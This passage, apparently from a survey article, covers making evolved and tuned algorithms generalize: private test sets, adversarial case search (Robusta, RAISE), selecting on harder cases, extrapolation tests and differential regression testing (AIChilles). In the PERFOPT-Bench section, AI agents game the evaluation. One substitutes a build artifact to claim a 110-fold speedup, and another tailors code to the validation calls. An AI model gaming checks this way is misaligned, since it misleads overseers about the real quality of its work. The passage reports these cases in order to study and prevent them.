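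These options work well together. An agent could get a full description and a few readable examples, while the evaluator scores its programs on hidden cases. None of these studies compared all three options on the same task, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that too many hints about the solution can make a search settle on one approach too early. The starting program can do the same. In one of their tasks, which reorders table rows so that a language model can reuse earlier work, searches that started from copies of the best published program never scored above 0.74. Starting from several different programs raised the best score to 0.7755. That score was measured on the evaluation cases, so it is evidence that the search improved, but not that the resulting program generalizes better.

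### A private set and changing cases

A private set is a group of cases that the search never uses for scoring and that someone checks only occasionally. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes one used in a search for a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The developers collected input shapes from the kernel's real users, gave half to the search, and kept the other half to test whether the resulting rule applied more widely. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule written by experts. That average covers all kernels, so it doesn't show whether the gain was smaller on the held-out half.

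An even split of one collection protects well against luck, but it can't reveal a problem with shapes that no current user has. It also leaves fewer cases for the search. With only 20 shapes, holding back ten makes the expected inflation about 1.4 times as large.

Each check of the private set reveals something about it, even if the answer is only "better" or "not better". After k such answers, the search could have reached at most 2^k different candidates, so 2^k can replace K in the earlier bound for scores between 0 and 1. With 200 random private cases and 95% confidence, the measured mean of any checked candidate is within 0.13 of its real mean after five checks, but only within 0.31 after 50. Checking every tenth round is therefore much safer than checking every round. The final claim still needs to be tested on cases that influenced no decision.

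Drawing fresh cases in every round prevents a program from succeeding by memorizing old ones. For a fair comparison, the evaluator must then also run the old winner on the new cases, which takes more time. Fresh cases also can't correct a generator that is too narrow. FunSearch could have drawn new uniform instances forever without any of them containing an item smaller than 20.

Another approach is to change the cases deliberately. *DHEvo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for rules that help solve optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It pairs each instance with a rule and keeps the highest-scoring pairs, assuming that the instances in them are typical of their class. This stops a few strange instances from dominating the search, but a high score may also mean that an instance is easy. Two other systems, Robusta and RAISE, instead look for cases on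 which the current rule fails.

### Fewer candidates or shorter programs

Limiting the number of candidates saves money but does little for reliability, because score inflation grows so slowly with that number. The loss from stopping early depends on the task. In half of the contest runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program had appeared by about round 49 of 100. For the mathematical tasks, it took until round 75 for half of the runs to reach their best program. It is better to stop when the private score stops improving than after a fixed number of rounds.

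The earlier bound based on description length is a reason to penalize complexity, but a short program can also fit an unrepresentative sample, and the bin-packing results don't support judging programs by length alone. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last despite being about half a dozen lines long, and its best uniform rule came second despite being a long list of conditions.

A strong penalty on program length could also lead the search to remove a branch that handles rare inputs correctly. Length seems most useful for breaking ties. If two candidates' scores differ by less than the measurement error, the search should keep the shorter one.

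### Robusta: feeding back failures

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) built Robusta, a system that finds a rule's failures, explains them, and designs a separate rule for each kind. They tested it on a rule Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The rule sends small demands along their shortest paths and then routes the rest optimally. It is fast, but the small demands can use up capacity that the large ones need.

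Robusta works in five steps:

1. An analysis program compares a mathematical model of the rule with the optimal solution and finds inputs on which the rule does much worse.
2. A second program expands these inputs into regions, which are groups of inputs that cause a similar failure.
3. For each region, the system records where the rule and the optimal solution made different choices. One language model summarizes the pattern, and another turns it into suggestions for improving the code.
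4. A search like FunSearch's evolves a separate rule for each region. It uses the suggestions, shows the language model some of the worst failures, and favors candidates with a smaller worst-case gap from the optimum.
5. When the finished program runs, the operator either picks the rule for the region that the current traffic belongs to or runs several rules in parallel and takes the best result.

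In one region, a few large demands shared bottlenecks with many small ones. The specialized rule gave capacity to the large demands first, reversing the usual order. That order would be a poor choice for ordinary traffic, but the rule only had to work in that region.

Karimi and colleagues compared Robusta with FunSearch on a network of 20 nodes and 30 links, using 1,500 held-out inputs. They repeated each search 20 times. The gaps below are percentages of the starting rule's worst gap:

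| Method | Worst gap | Average gap | Running time of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 14% | 2.07% | 0.96 times the original |
| Robusta | 0.5% | 0.01% | The same as the original |

The worst gap was 28 times smaller with Robusta. Part of the advantage came from choosing better cases, since FunSearch also found better rules when it used inputs on which the starting rule failed. In a separate test of a single search step, suggestions helped more than raw failures or explanations. Karimi and colleagues think this is because suggestions keep the prompt short.

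The comparison has an important gap because Karimi and colleagues found the failures and regions only once, for the starting rule, and reused them throughout. They didn't repeat the analysis for new rules because it needs a mathematical model of each rule, which the language models couldn't write for the new code. A new rule could have had a weakness that these inputs didn't trigger, so 0.5% is the worst result on the tested inputs, not a guaranteed maximum. Fixing this would require running a regression finder on each new winner inside the loop.

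The main experiment also covers only one routing problem on a small network. On a network with 196 nodes, the starting rule's worst gap was 46%, and rules designed on a smaller network reduced it to 27% without further changes. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the 28-fold improvement.

### RAISE: searching near the training cases

Robusta needs a model of the rule and a way to compute the optimum, while *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) needs only an evaluator. It searches for the hardest cases within a set distance of the training instances. Without that limit, the search might return bizarre inputs that no user will ever have, and a rule designed for those could do worse on ordinary ones.

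Let S be the set of training instances and B_ε(S) the set of all cases within a distance ε of at least one of them. For bin packing, the distance measures how much two distributions of item sizes differ on average. The goal is to find

h* = the rule h that maximizes the lowest value of eval(h, s) over all cases s in B_ε(S),

where eval is the score and higher is better. No program can check all those cases, so RAISE approximates the goal by alternating between two searches:

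1. A language model evolves rules on the current cases, starting with five training instances.
2. Every five generations, a second search takes the best rule so far and looks for a case on which it does badly. Each attempt consists of 18 numbers that describe a distribution of item sizes as a mixture of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks.
3. If an attempted distribution p is too far from the nearest training instance b, RAISE replaces it with b + (ε / d) · (p − b), where d is the distance between p and b. This moves p straight toward b until the distance is exactly ε.
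4. The system generates items from the resulting distribution and runs the rule on them. It keeps the most damaging half of its eight attempts, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for four generations.
5. It adds the worst case it found to the evaluation cases, scores all the current rules again, and returns to step 1.

The second search takes little compute because it makes no calls to a language model. RAISE departs from its stated goal by ranking rules by their average score over the collected cases, because ranking by the lowest score made the search unstable.

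Liu and colleagues trained on Weibull items and tested on five other distributions. With 5,000 items and bins that hold 200, the average excess over the lower bound was:

| Rule | Training instances | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| EoH | 5 | 4.78% |
| Best Fit | None | 1.95% |
| EoH-S, a version of EoH for varied cases | 128 | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 5 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 5 | **1.67%** |
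| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 5 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 5 | 1.93% |

Searching for hard cases reduced the average excess across all 60 bin-packing data sets from 3.60% to 1.95%. But the advantage over Best Fit is slight, and two of the four distances did worse than Best Fit. The main results use ε = 0.002, which did best on these test data, so they probably overstate performance slightly. EoH-S came close to RAISE, which suggests that a varied set of cases gives much of the same protection to anyone who can collect one.

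The paper states that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times when the distribution changes, but the 19-fold difference in its results is between two methods. With exponentially distributed sizes, EoH's excess was 5.303% and RAISE's, with ε = 0.005, was 0.273%. This difference doesn't measure how much EoH declined from its own training distribution. Best Fit, which needs no training, reached 0.300% on the same data.

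Of the 95 data sets tested, 20 involved scheduling jobs on machines and 15 involved routing vehicles. The changed distributions did little harm on these 35. EoH still clearly beat the classic scheduling rules, and RAISE improved on EoH by about 1% or less in most settings and was slightly worse in one. The distance limit itself is hard to judge, because two versions of RAISE that relaxed it in different ways had an average excess of 2.01% and 5.96% on the bin-packing data sets. RAISE also varies only one quantity at a time, such as item size, while real workloads often change in several ways at once.

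### Fitting the cases or exploiting the evaluator

In *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), AI agents both fitted the cases and exploited the evaluator. The study tested seven combinations of language models and agent software on speeding up 12 deliberately slow C programs. Agents could check their work with a test script, but the final evaluation used hidden inputs.

On a climate model, one agent using GPT-5.5 produced a raw speedup of 110 times. Cui and colleagues discarded the result after an audit found that the agent had substituted a build artifact, a file produced by building the program. The other six combinations achieved verified speedups of 6.7 to 15.9 times. Timing the 110-fold program on more climate data might not have exposed the substitution. The evaluator can better prevent this by building every submission from its source code in a clean directory.

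Another agent studied how the validation code called its program, worked out what the calls had in common, and rewrote the program to suit them. This is closer to fitting the cases, and testing the program with different calls can reveal it. Cui and colleagues suggest replacing the benchmark's contents with equivalent ones and checking whether the speedup remains. They don't treat all specialization as cheating, so the task description has to state how general the solution must be.

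The audit identified seven shortcut cases. For the other six, Cui and colleagues reran the task with stricter instructions to treat the benchmark as a black box and a warning that the final evaluation might use a different one. Three of the six then achieved verified speedups of more than ten times, so those agents were also capable of ordinary optimization. The other three reached between 1.0 and 1.2 times. These numbers come from single runs, and only one expert reviewed the suspicious cases, so we can't tell from them how common such shortcuts are.

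## Picking the winner on larger and harder cases than it was tuned on

Held-out cases from the same range as the search's cases can't show how a candidate will do on much larger inputs. Those inputs are often the ones users care about, but they may be too slow to use in a search. Styles and Hoos (2013), in *Ordered Racing Protocols for Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, count a case as too hard for tuning if a search can't run it at least a thousand times. For a 24-hour search, that limit is 86 seconds per run. If the real jobs take three hours each, a thousand runs would take 125 days.

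Choosing among finished candidates takes far fewer runs than finding them. Testing 20 finalists on 10 cases takes 200 runs, so the final choice can use cases too slow to run during the search.

### 300 searches for a faster traveling-salesman solver

The traveling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In *Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, Styles, Hoos and Müller (2012) wanted to speed up LKH, a solver that finds very good tours without proving that they are the shortest. LKH's default settings could take hours on maps with several thousand cities, and a single tuning run on such maps would have taken up to a year. The researchers therefore tuned LKH on similar maps with 200 to 1,500 cities, which the default settings solved in less than a minute.

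The maps came from TSPLIB, a standard collection of mostly industrial and geographic problems. It contains only 111 maps, so the researchers made more by deleting 10, 20 or 30% of the cities from existing ones. The test set had 3,192 maps with up to 6,000 cities. LKH had to reach a target tour length taken from a long run of its default configuration, and runs that didn't reach it in time got the usual tenfold timeout penalty.

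The first searches, which used ParamILS, produced settings that did very well on the small maps but were often slower than the default on the large ones. To find out why, Styles and colleagues ran 300 independent 24-hour searches and tested all 300 winners on the large maps. A setting's score on the small maps was a poor predictor of its score on the large ones. Some of the 300 settings were still good, and the best was 3.19 times as fast as the default on the test set. But the standard procedure keeps the setting with the best training score, so it was unlikely to pick a good one.

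The paper doesn't identify which parameters caused the mismatch. LKH starts with preprocessing, which sometimes reaches the target by itself, and then improves the tour with a randomized local search. The best balance between these two phases may change with the number of cities.

### Training on easy cases and selecting on intermediate ones

Styles and colleagues kept the searches as they were and changed only the last step:

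1. Run several independent searches on easy cases.
2. Keep the winner of each search as a finalist.
3. Run the finalists on intermediate cases and ship the one that does best.

The search program needs no changes, and a team can apply the last step to finalists left over from old searches.

With its default configuration, LKH took 1 to 52 seconds on the easy maps and 350 to 580 seconds on the intermediate ones. The paper describes the intermediate range as the 12.5th to 20th percentile of difficulty in the test set. That can't be right, because the average test map took only about 240 seconds. The range matches 12.5 to 20% of 2,900 seconds, the 99th percentile of running time on the test set, and a second solver's figures fit the same pattern. So anyone copying the method should select on cases that take roughly an eighth to a fifth as long as the hardest ones, which for LKH were slower than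 the average test map.

The study compared three protocols on three programs. The second program was the optimizer CPLEX, applied to planning wildlife corridors for grizzly bears. The third was Fuego, which plays Go by simulating random continuations of the game. It used 10,000 simulations in the easy setting, 100,000 in the intermediate one and 300,000 in the test. The table shows median results on the hard test cases. For LKH and CPLEX they are speedups over the default, and for Fuego they are win rates divided by the default's win rate:

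| Program and total processor time | Train easy, select easy | Train easy, select intermediate | Train and select intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH, 20 days | 0.76 | **1.29** | 0.92 |
| LKH, 100 days | 0.61 | **1.71** | 0.97 |
| CPLEX, 1 day | 1.63 | **2.00** | 1.87 |
| CPLEX, 5 days | 2.36 | **2.64** | 1.98 |
| Fuego as black, 50 days | 1.08 | **1.12** | 1.10 |
| Fuego as black, 150 days | 0.94 | **1.17** | 1.06 |
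| Fuego as white, 50 days | 1.13 | 1.27 | **1.32** |
| Fuego as white, 150 days | 1.25 | **1.41** | 1.34 |

The new protocol beat the standard one in every row, by between 4% (Fuego as black, 50 days) and 180% (LKH, 100 days). For LKH, selecting on intermediate maps raised the processor time per search from 1,459 to 2,640 minutes. The standard protocol could therefore run nearly twice as many searches in the same time, but it still did worse. The extra time was always less than half of the total.

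On LKH, more computing time made the standard protocol's winner worse on large maps. Between 20 and 100 days, its speedup fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on the large maps, while rising from 3.26 to 4.88 on the small ones. Each additional search is another chance to find a setting that is excellent on small maps and bad on large ones, and the standard protocol picks such a setting when it appears.

Training on intermediate cases usually did worse than training on easy ones, probably because it allowed fewer evaluations per search. Even training cases as large as the target are not always best. *Can We Use Small/Easy Problems to Tune Algorithms for Large/Difficult Problems?* (2019) tuned traveling-salesman algorithms on maps of different sizes and tested each one on every size. In several cases, the best algorithm for a given size was one tuned on smaller maps.

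The standard protocol selected the winner on its training cases, while the new one selected it on cases that were both new and harder. Styles and colleagues didn't try selecting on new easy cases, so some of the improvement may come from the cases being new rather than harder. The medians also come from resampling one pool of searches per program, so they don't show how much the results would differ with a new pool.

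### Racing the finalists

Running every finalist on every intermediate case wastes time on finalists that are clearly losing. Styles and Hoos replaced this step with a race:

1. Sort the intermediate cases by how long the default takes on them, fastest first.
2. Run all remaining finalists on the next case and find the current leader.
3. Compare the leader with each other finalist by a permutation test. For each case, swap the two running times with probability one half. Repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the shuffled times favor the leader at least as much as the real ones do.
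4. Drop a finalist if this happens rarely enough, then return to step 2. Stop when one finalist is left or when the time or the cases run out.

Since the leader is compared with every other finalist, each comparison needs a strict threshold. With n finalists and an overall error rate of 10%, that threshold is 0.1/(n − 1), or about 0.011 for ten finalists. Even if the leader wins all of the first m cases, random swaps reproduce that result with probability 1/2^m, which first falls below 0.011 at m = 7. All ten finalists must therefore run on at least seven cases, so putting the fast cases first saves time.

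On LKH with 50 days of processor time, the race raised the median speedup from 1.52 to 1.85. A perfect choice after the same number of days of searching would have reached 2.11. With 100 days, the race matched the perfect choice at 2.29, while a race with the cases in random order reached 2.11. Across all experiments, Styles and Hoos report settings up to 25% better in the same total time, or equally good settings in up to 45% less time. Individual races varied much more, with speedups from 1.25 to 3.10 in the middle 80% of simulated 50-day experiments.

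No selection method can help if all the finalists are bad. With a different tuner, SMAC, and 40 days of processor time, the median choice for a CPLEX problem about woodpecker habitats ran at 0.79 times the speed of the default, and even a perfect choice among the finalists reached only 0.95. Including the old version as an extra finalist would be a sensible precaution and would take little extra work.

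Styles and Hoos also point out that a better tuner could have made the LKH results worse. A perfect tuner would always have found the settings with the highest training scores, and none of those did well on the large maps. The good settings turned up only because the searches were imperfect and ended in different places. For AI agents, this suggests taking finalists from several independent runs, or choosing programs that use different algorithms, because twenty small edits of the top-scoring program would probably all fail on the same large inputs.

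### Settings that change with size

A tuner can look for a formula that gives the right setting for each problem size, instead of one setting that works at every size. *Predicting parameter configurations for tuning effective algorithms on very large instances* (Mascia, Birattari and Stützle) tried this on the quadratic assignment problem, which involves placing facilities so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. The algorithm being tuned had one parameter, which controlled how much it explored new arrangements instead of refining the current one.

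The best value depends on the time available as well as the size. With plenty of time on a small case, the algorithm benefits from exploring. On a very large case, it has to spend most of its time refining. A small case with a short time limit can therefore be a better model of a large case than the same small case with a long limit. So Mascia and colleagues fitted two formulas together: t(s), the time limit for tuning at size s, and p(s), the parameter value at that size and time limit. They chose the formulas that minimize

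the sum over small sizes s of w(s) · [cost with p(s) − cost with the best parameter value],

where both costs use the time limit t(s), and the weights w(s) can give very small cases less influence. On very large cases, the extrapolated values were extremely close to the best ones. Mascia, Birattari and Stützle (2013), in *Tuning Algorithms for Tackling Large Instances*, then applied the method to a second algorithm for the same problem.

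*MATE* (2020) describes a tuner that learns readable formulas for setting a parameter from the features of a case. It did better than the established tuners SMAC and irace on unseen larger cases. But MATE handles only one parameter so far, and a GPU kernel may have a dozen that affect one another. It also assumes that the formula holds beyond the measured sizes, which still needs checking on at least one large case.

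### When a sample of a large input is enough

People often compare algorithms on a random sample of a large input, which takes less compute than running them on the whole input. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* (Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025) provides the first theoretical guarantees for this practice. It covers three algorithms for clustering, which divides data points into groups, and two for max-cut, which splits a network into two parts with as many connections as possible between them.

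An earlier version, *From Large to Small Datasets* (Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and Vitercik, 2024), explains the conditions for clustering. One of the algorithms, k-means++, builds groups around centers that it picks at random, favoring points far from the centers it already has. The sample size that guarantees a good estimate of its accuracy grows in proportion to

ζ = n · (the highest probability that any single point has of becoming the next center),

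where n is the number of points and the maximum covers every set of centers that the algorithm could already have. If all points are about equally likely, ζ is close to 1. If one point is almost certain to be picked, ζ is close to n and sampling saves nothing. Under certain conditions on the data, ζ doesn't grow with n, so the same sample size works for any amount of data. In an example with images of handwritten digits, 5% of the data was enough to show that k-means++ was more accurate than a rival algorithm.

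Single-linkage clustering is more fragile. It repeatedly merges the two closest groups, so one point between two groups can join them. Chatziafratis and colleagues constructed data sets where deleting one randomly chosen point has a 23% chance of changing the accuracy by at least a twelfth.

This suggests being careful with samples whenever a small part of the input can determine the result. A scheduler's result, for example, may depend on one huge job that a 5% sample will usually miss. The guarantees cover accuracy but not speed, which can differ because a 5% sample may fit into a processor's cache when the full data doesn't. They also don't apply to an unrelated small benchmark, because the sample has to come from the large input.

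### Least-squares solvers outside their training range

In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve to evolve solvers for the least-squares problem, which is to find the linear formula that best fits a set of data. A solver passes if the error of its fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error, so a smaller ε makes a case harder without making it larger.

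The evolved solvers performed well on larger inputs. One search used particle-physics data with 100,000 rows per matrix. On matrices with a million rows and ε = 10⁻⁴, the solver it produced took 20.7 seconds, compared with 41.4 for the fastest standard solver.

Another solver, also evolved at ε = 10⁻⁴, beat all the standard ones across a range of sizes and condition numbers (which measure how strongly a matrix can amplify small errors). It also worked at looser targets, but at ε = 10⁻⁶ its answers were not accurate enough. The search had rewarded speed once an answer met the target, so accuracy beyond 10⁻⁴ earned no credit. An extrapolation test that only increased the matrix size would have missed this failure.

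A third solver used only a sample of the matrix's rows to save time. Pirazzini and Lange tested it on eight kinds of matrix, with 15 runs for each. It passed every run on the four kinds in which all rows were about equally important. On the other four, where a few rows carried much of the information, it failed every run, with worst errors between 0.83 and 23 against a target of 0.0001. It was also slower than the standard solver on those four.

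They then repeated the search with two of the ten training matrices replaced by difficult ones. The new solver passed 11 to 13 of the 15 runs on each difficult kind, and its worst error was 0.00027. It was only 5 to 6% slower than the previous solver on ordinary matrices, which seems acceptable. Each search cost around $10 in language-model fees, so repeating one with better cases is cheap. However, the new solver still misses its target in some runs, so its answers need to be checked before anyone relies on them.

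### A practical extrapolation test

The following test compares an old version of a program with a new one:

1. Before the search, set aside the largest sizes that are affordable to run at all, one machine and one type of workload.
2. After choosing the winner, time both versions on the same inputs at four or more sizes, each about twice the previous one.
3. Fit T(n) = a · n^b to each version's times. Taking logarithms gives log T = log a + b · log n, so b is the slope of a straight line.
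4. Compare the exponents. If the new version has the higher one, calculate the size at which the two versions tie:

   n = (a_old / a_new)^(1 / (b_new − b_old)).

5. Run both versions on the held-out sizes, machine and workload, and compare the times at the largest sizes with the fitted curves.

Suppose the old version takes 10 milliseconds at n = 1,000 and grows linearly, while the new one takes 2 milliseconds and grows quadratically:

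| n | Old version | New version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 ms | 2 ms | 5 |
| 2,000 | 20 ms | 8 ms | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 40 ms | 32 ms | 1.25 |
| 5,000 | 50 ms | 50 ms | 1 |
| 20,000 | 200 ms | 800 ms | 0.25 |

A search that used only the first three sizes would measure a geometric-mean speedup of 2.5, with the new version faster in every case. But the speedup halves each time n doubles, which is a clear warning even before the two versions tie at n = 5,000. At n = 20,000, the new version is four times slower. The evolved Prism program, whose work grew with the square of the number of GPUs, would probably have shown the same pattern.

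The code has to be run on the held-out machine, because running times converted from another machine can be far off. *Empirical Algorithmics* (2014) checked the common practice of timing one benchmark program on two computers and using the ratio to convert other programs' running times. For one run, the conversion predicted 27.4 seconds, but the program took 5.9. Part of the error may have come from the benchmark being written in C and the program in Java.

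Holding out a type of workload can also change which candidate is picked, as it did for the evolved cache rules, whose ranking reversed on Google's traces.

### Where the fitted curve misleads

Timing noise is usually a minor problem. With four sizes, each double the last, and 5% noise in each time, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.03. That changes the predicted time by about 7% at a size ten times the middle of the measured range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), which covers predicting the performance of machine-learning models, shows that this uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the measured range. It also recommends holding out some sizes to test the fit.

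The bigger danger is that running time doesn't follow a single power of n. For example, a program with a fixed startup time of 10 milliseconds plus n²/1,000,000 milliseconds of work takes 11, 14, 26 and 74 milliseconds at n = 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The fitted exponent is 0.91, which looks slightly better than linear. At n = 64,000 the fit predicts about 0.4 seconds, but the program takes 4.1. The last two measurements give a better indication, because the time nearly triples when n doubles from 4,000 to 8,000. Calculating the exponent from the largest sizes alone, and checking whether it is still rising, can therefore help.

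Running time jumps when the data no longer fits in the processor's cache. A square matrix of 8-byte numbers takes up 8 megabytes at n = 1,000 and 128 megabytes at n = 4,000, so the first may fit in cache while the second probably won't. If the measured sizes lie on both sides of the limit, the fitted exponent comes out too high. If they all lie below it, the fit leaves out the slowdown. The two versions may also reach the limit at different sizes if one uses more memory. The remedy is to fit each side separately and measure several sizes on the side where real use falls.

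The exponent can also depend on a second quantity. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) fitted running time against the number of data points separately for each number of dimensions. One program's exponent approached 2 at 200 or more dimensions, while those of two alternatives stayed lower. According to the paper, such exponents also depend on the range of sizes, the hardware, the number of threads and the data, and they don't prove how an algorithm's running time grows in general.

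For some programs, input size explains little of the running time. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) gives the example of KADABRA, a network-analysis program whose running times vary widely between networks of similar size, possibly because the times depend on the longest distance across the network. The guidelines recommend modeling one program's time as a function of the other's on the same input. If log T_new rises faster than log T_old, the new version becomes slower relative to the old one as inputs get harder. This comparison doesn't require knowing what makes an input hard.

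None of these fits can predict a crash. A version that runs out of memory at n = 50,000 may follow its curve perfectly up to that point, so both versions should run at least once at the largest size users are likely to need, even if that takes all night.

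## Searching for inputs on which the new version is worse

Random held-out cases usually miss rare regressions. If a new version fails on one input in 10,000, 300 random cases will miss the failure 97% of the time. But a program can search for such inputs directly. It runs the old and new versions on the same input, measures how much worse the new one does, and changes the input to widen the gap.

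### The old version as the reference

A tester normally has to know the right answer to each test. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, avoided this by giving the same randomly generated C program to several compilers. If one compiler crashed, or the program it compiled printed something different from the others, there was probably a bug.

Hundreds of teams at Google compare a modified program with an earlier version in this way. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) surveyed 117 engineers there, about 70% of whom used a known good version as the reference. The engineers valued these tests as a supplement to unit tests, but complained that the tests were slow and often reported differences that didn't matter.

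Optimized code needs a different comparison because two correct programs may give different answers. Two bin-packing rules, for example, can place every item differently and both be valid. The tester therefore compares the quality of the answers, along with running time and memory use.

Coleman and Krishnamachari (2024), in *Comparing Task Graph Scheduling Algorithms*, did this for algorithms that assign linked tasks to a network of computers. Their program, PISA, looks for the input that maximizes

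finishing time of A's schedule / finishing time of B's schedule.

PISA starts from a small random input and changes one thing at a time, such as the speed of a computer or the length of a task. It keeps changes that raise the ratio. Early on, it also keeps some that lower the ratio, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

For each of 15 published algorithms, PISA found an input on which another algorithm finished at least twice as fast, and for ten of them, an input on which another was at least five times as fast. For nearly every pair of algorithms, it found some inputs that favored one and some that favored the other. The effect remained when the search was restricted to realistic scientific workloads. On one type of workload, a standard algorithm called HEFT was about 20% worse than MaxMin on one input, and MaxMin was about 11% worse than HEFT on another. So one bad input doesn't show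 that a new version is worse overall.

### How AIChilles searches

AIChilles, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, looks for inputs that meet one of their four conditions for a hidden weakness: a crash or invalid result, a longer running time, higher memory use, or a worse answer. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract the input space.** A parser reads the evaluator's code and lists its constants, default arguments and literal values. A language model then works out which of these quantities can vary, over what range, and in what combinations. In Prism, for example, no single model may need more memory than one GPU has.
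2. **Check validity on the old program.** The tool generates inputs and runs the old program on them. If the old program fails, the language model gets the error message and corrects the input generator.
3. **Search separately for each kind of regression.** Four agents modify inputs, each aiming at one of the four conditions. The tool runs both programs to check every result, so the agents' opinions don't count.
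4. **Favor new behavior.** The tool counts how often each line of the new program runs. It sorts inputs into groups with similar counts and keeps the input with the largest regression in each group.
5. **Combine duplicates.** For each bad input, the tool finds the function whose lines dominated the run. Inputs with the same kind of regression and the same dominant function count as one weakness.

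The parser is there because a language model alone was unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues asked one to list Prism's parameters, the number it listed varied widely from run to run. With the parser, the generator never needed more than one correction.

A single agent that had found a crash kept producing variations of it, so the search was split among separate agents. On Prism and on transaction scheduling, one agent found only one kind of weakness, while separate agents found three.

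Counting how many times each line runs works better than two simpler measures of variety among inputs. The distance between inputs is misleading because inputs can look very different and still run the same code in the same way. Recording only which lines run doesn't help much either, since a slowdown often comes from a loop that earlier inputs also ran, but far fewer times. In a comparison of all three measures, searches using line counts uncovered the largest number of distinct weaknesses.

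Counting lines also slows a program down. According to *AIChilles Risk Discovery*, the project's web page, the tool counts them with Python's built-in tracing function. The paper's pseudocode, taken literally, times the new program with tracing on and the old one with tracing off, which would exaggerate slowdowns. A similar tool could avoid this by timing both programs again without tracing. Tracing overhead wouldn't explain a slowdown that keeps growing with the input, as the one in Prism does.

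### 49 weaknesses in 30 programs

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 evolved programs, taking the one with the highest benchmark score for each combination of five tasks, three evolution systems and two language models. The tasks were placing models on GPUs (Prism), balancing experts, ordering database transactions, transferring data between clouds, and reordering table rows for a language model. The evolution systems were OpenEvolve; AdaEvolve, which shifts effort toward the most productive directions; and Engram, which passes notes between a series of fresh agents. The language models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

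AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 in correctness and 6 in answer quality. All six Prism programs had at least one weakness. AdaEvolve's programs showed all four kinds, while Engram's showed only crashes and slowdowns, perhaps because Engram tended to stay closer to the original code.

For comparison, four other methods got the same input parameters and the same six-hour limit. Random testing drew every input independently. Mutational testing repeatedly altered the input with the largest gap so far. Property-based testing used Hypothesis, a Python library that tries to break a stated rule, in this case that the old program never beats the new one. The plain agent got all four goals in one prompt. The costs in the table are for Prism:

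| Method | Quality regressions found, all tasks | Processor hours | Language-model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 5.8 | None |
| Mutational | 0 | 6.0 | None |
| Property-based | 0 | 6.7 | None |
| Plain agent | 0 | 1.2 | $10.24 |
| AIChilles | 6 | 2.4 | $8.95 |

The gap between methods was smallest for crashes, which simple mutations sometimes found. Quality regressions often appeared only with a particular combination of parameters, so changing one parameter at a time didn't reveal them. On three of the five tasks, AIChilles made all its discoveries in the first 20 to 30 minutes.

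The count of 49 depends on how each program divides its work into functions. Two faults in one long function can count as one weakness, and one fault can count as two if different functions dominate on different inputs. The comparison also slightly favors AIChilles, because it searches for variety in the same line counts that define a distinct weakness. Neither problem affects the zeros in the table, because a method that finds no bad inputs has nothing to group.

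The 49 weaknesses are good evidence that a higher benchmark score doesn't make a program a safe replacement. They don't show that AI-written replacements are worse than human-written ones, because the two weren't compared. PISA's results suggest that human-written replacements would have many weaknesses too, since the algorithms it compared were all published and well known.

### Model placement: from 45 lines to 456

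Prism's original 45-line rule goes through the models only once. Engram's 456-line replacement tries several ways of ordering the models and several rules for placing them. After each attempt, it runs up to 25 rounds of repairs. In each round, it tries swapping models between every pair of GPUs and, after each swap, recalculates the highest pressure on any GPU (the load of its models divided by its free memory).

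With 10 GPUs there are 45 pairs to examine, and with 100 there are 4,950, before counting the models on each GPU. Search time matters because a cluster has to recompute the placement when demand changes, and until the search finishes it keeps using a placement that no longer fits the load.

The new program can also give worse placements. It accepts a swap only if that swap helps immediately, so it can get stuck when every single swap would make the placement worse but two together would improve it. Zhou and colleagues include this program in their discussion of quality regressions, but their later tally lists none for any Engram program. The slowdown is therefore better established than the worse placements. The shorter OpenEvolve replacement has a different quality problem, which comes from the sorting rule described earlier.

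### Expert balancing: a batch of 20 and only 8 experts

In the expert-balancing task, a program decides how many copies of each expert to keep, so that several copies can share a busy expert's work. The original program adds one copy at a time to the expert with the highest load per copy, recalculating the loads after each addition.

A replacement that AdaEvolve produced with Claude Opus 4.6 saves time by adding copies in batches of 20. For each batch, it lists the busiest experts and gives one copy to each. AIChilles tried it with 8 experts and 288 copies. The list had only 8 entries, but the program still tried to read 20, so it crashed. It will crash the same way on any model with fewer than 20 experts whenever there is a full batch to fill.

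The result for 288 copies of 8 experts still matters, because the old program handled that input and the new one's requirement of at least 20 experts is undocumented. Someone could object that nobody would run 36 copies of each expert, and such objections can be fair. McKeeman heard this one from developers so often that his paper lists "Nobody would do that" as a typical reply.

Adding copies in batches also balances the load worse, even when nothing crashes. Suppose four experts have loads of 100, 10, 10 and 10, with one copy each, and there are three copies to add. The original program gives all three to the first expert, whose load per copy falls to 25. The new program, adding them in a batch of three, gives one each to three different experts, so the first expert's load per copy falls only to 50. Zhou and colleagues found that the new program's disadvantage grew with the number of experts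 and layers in the model.

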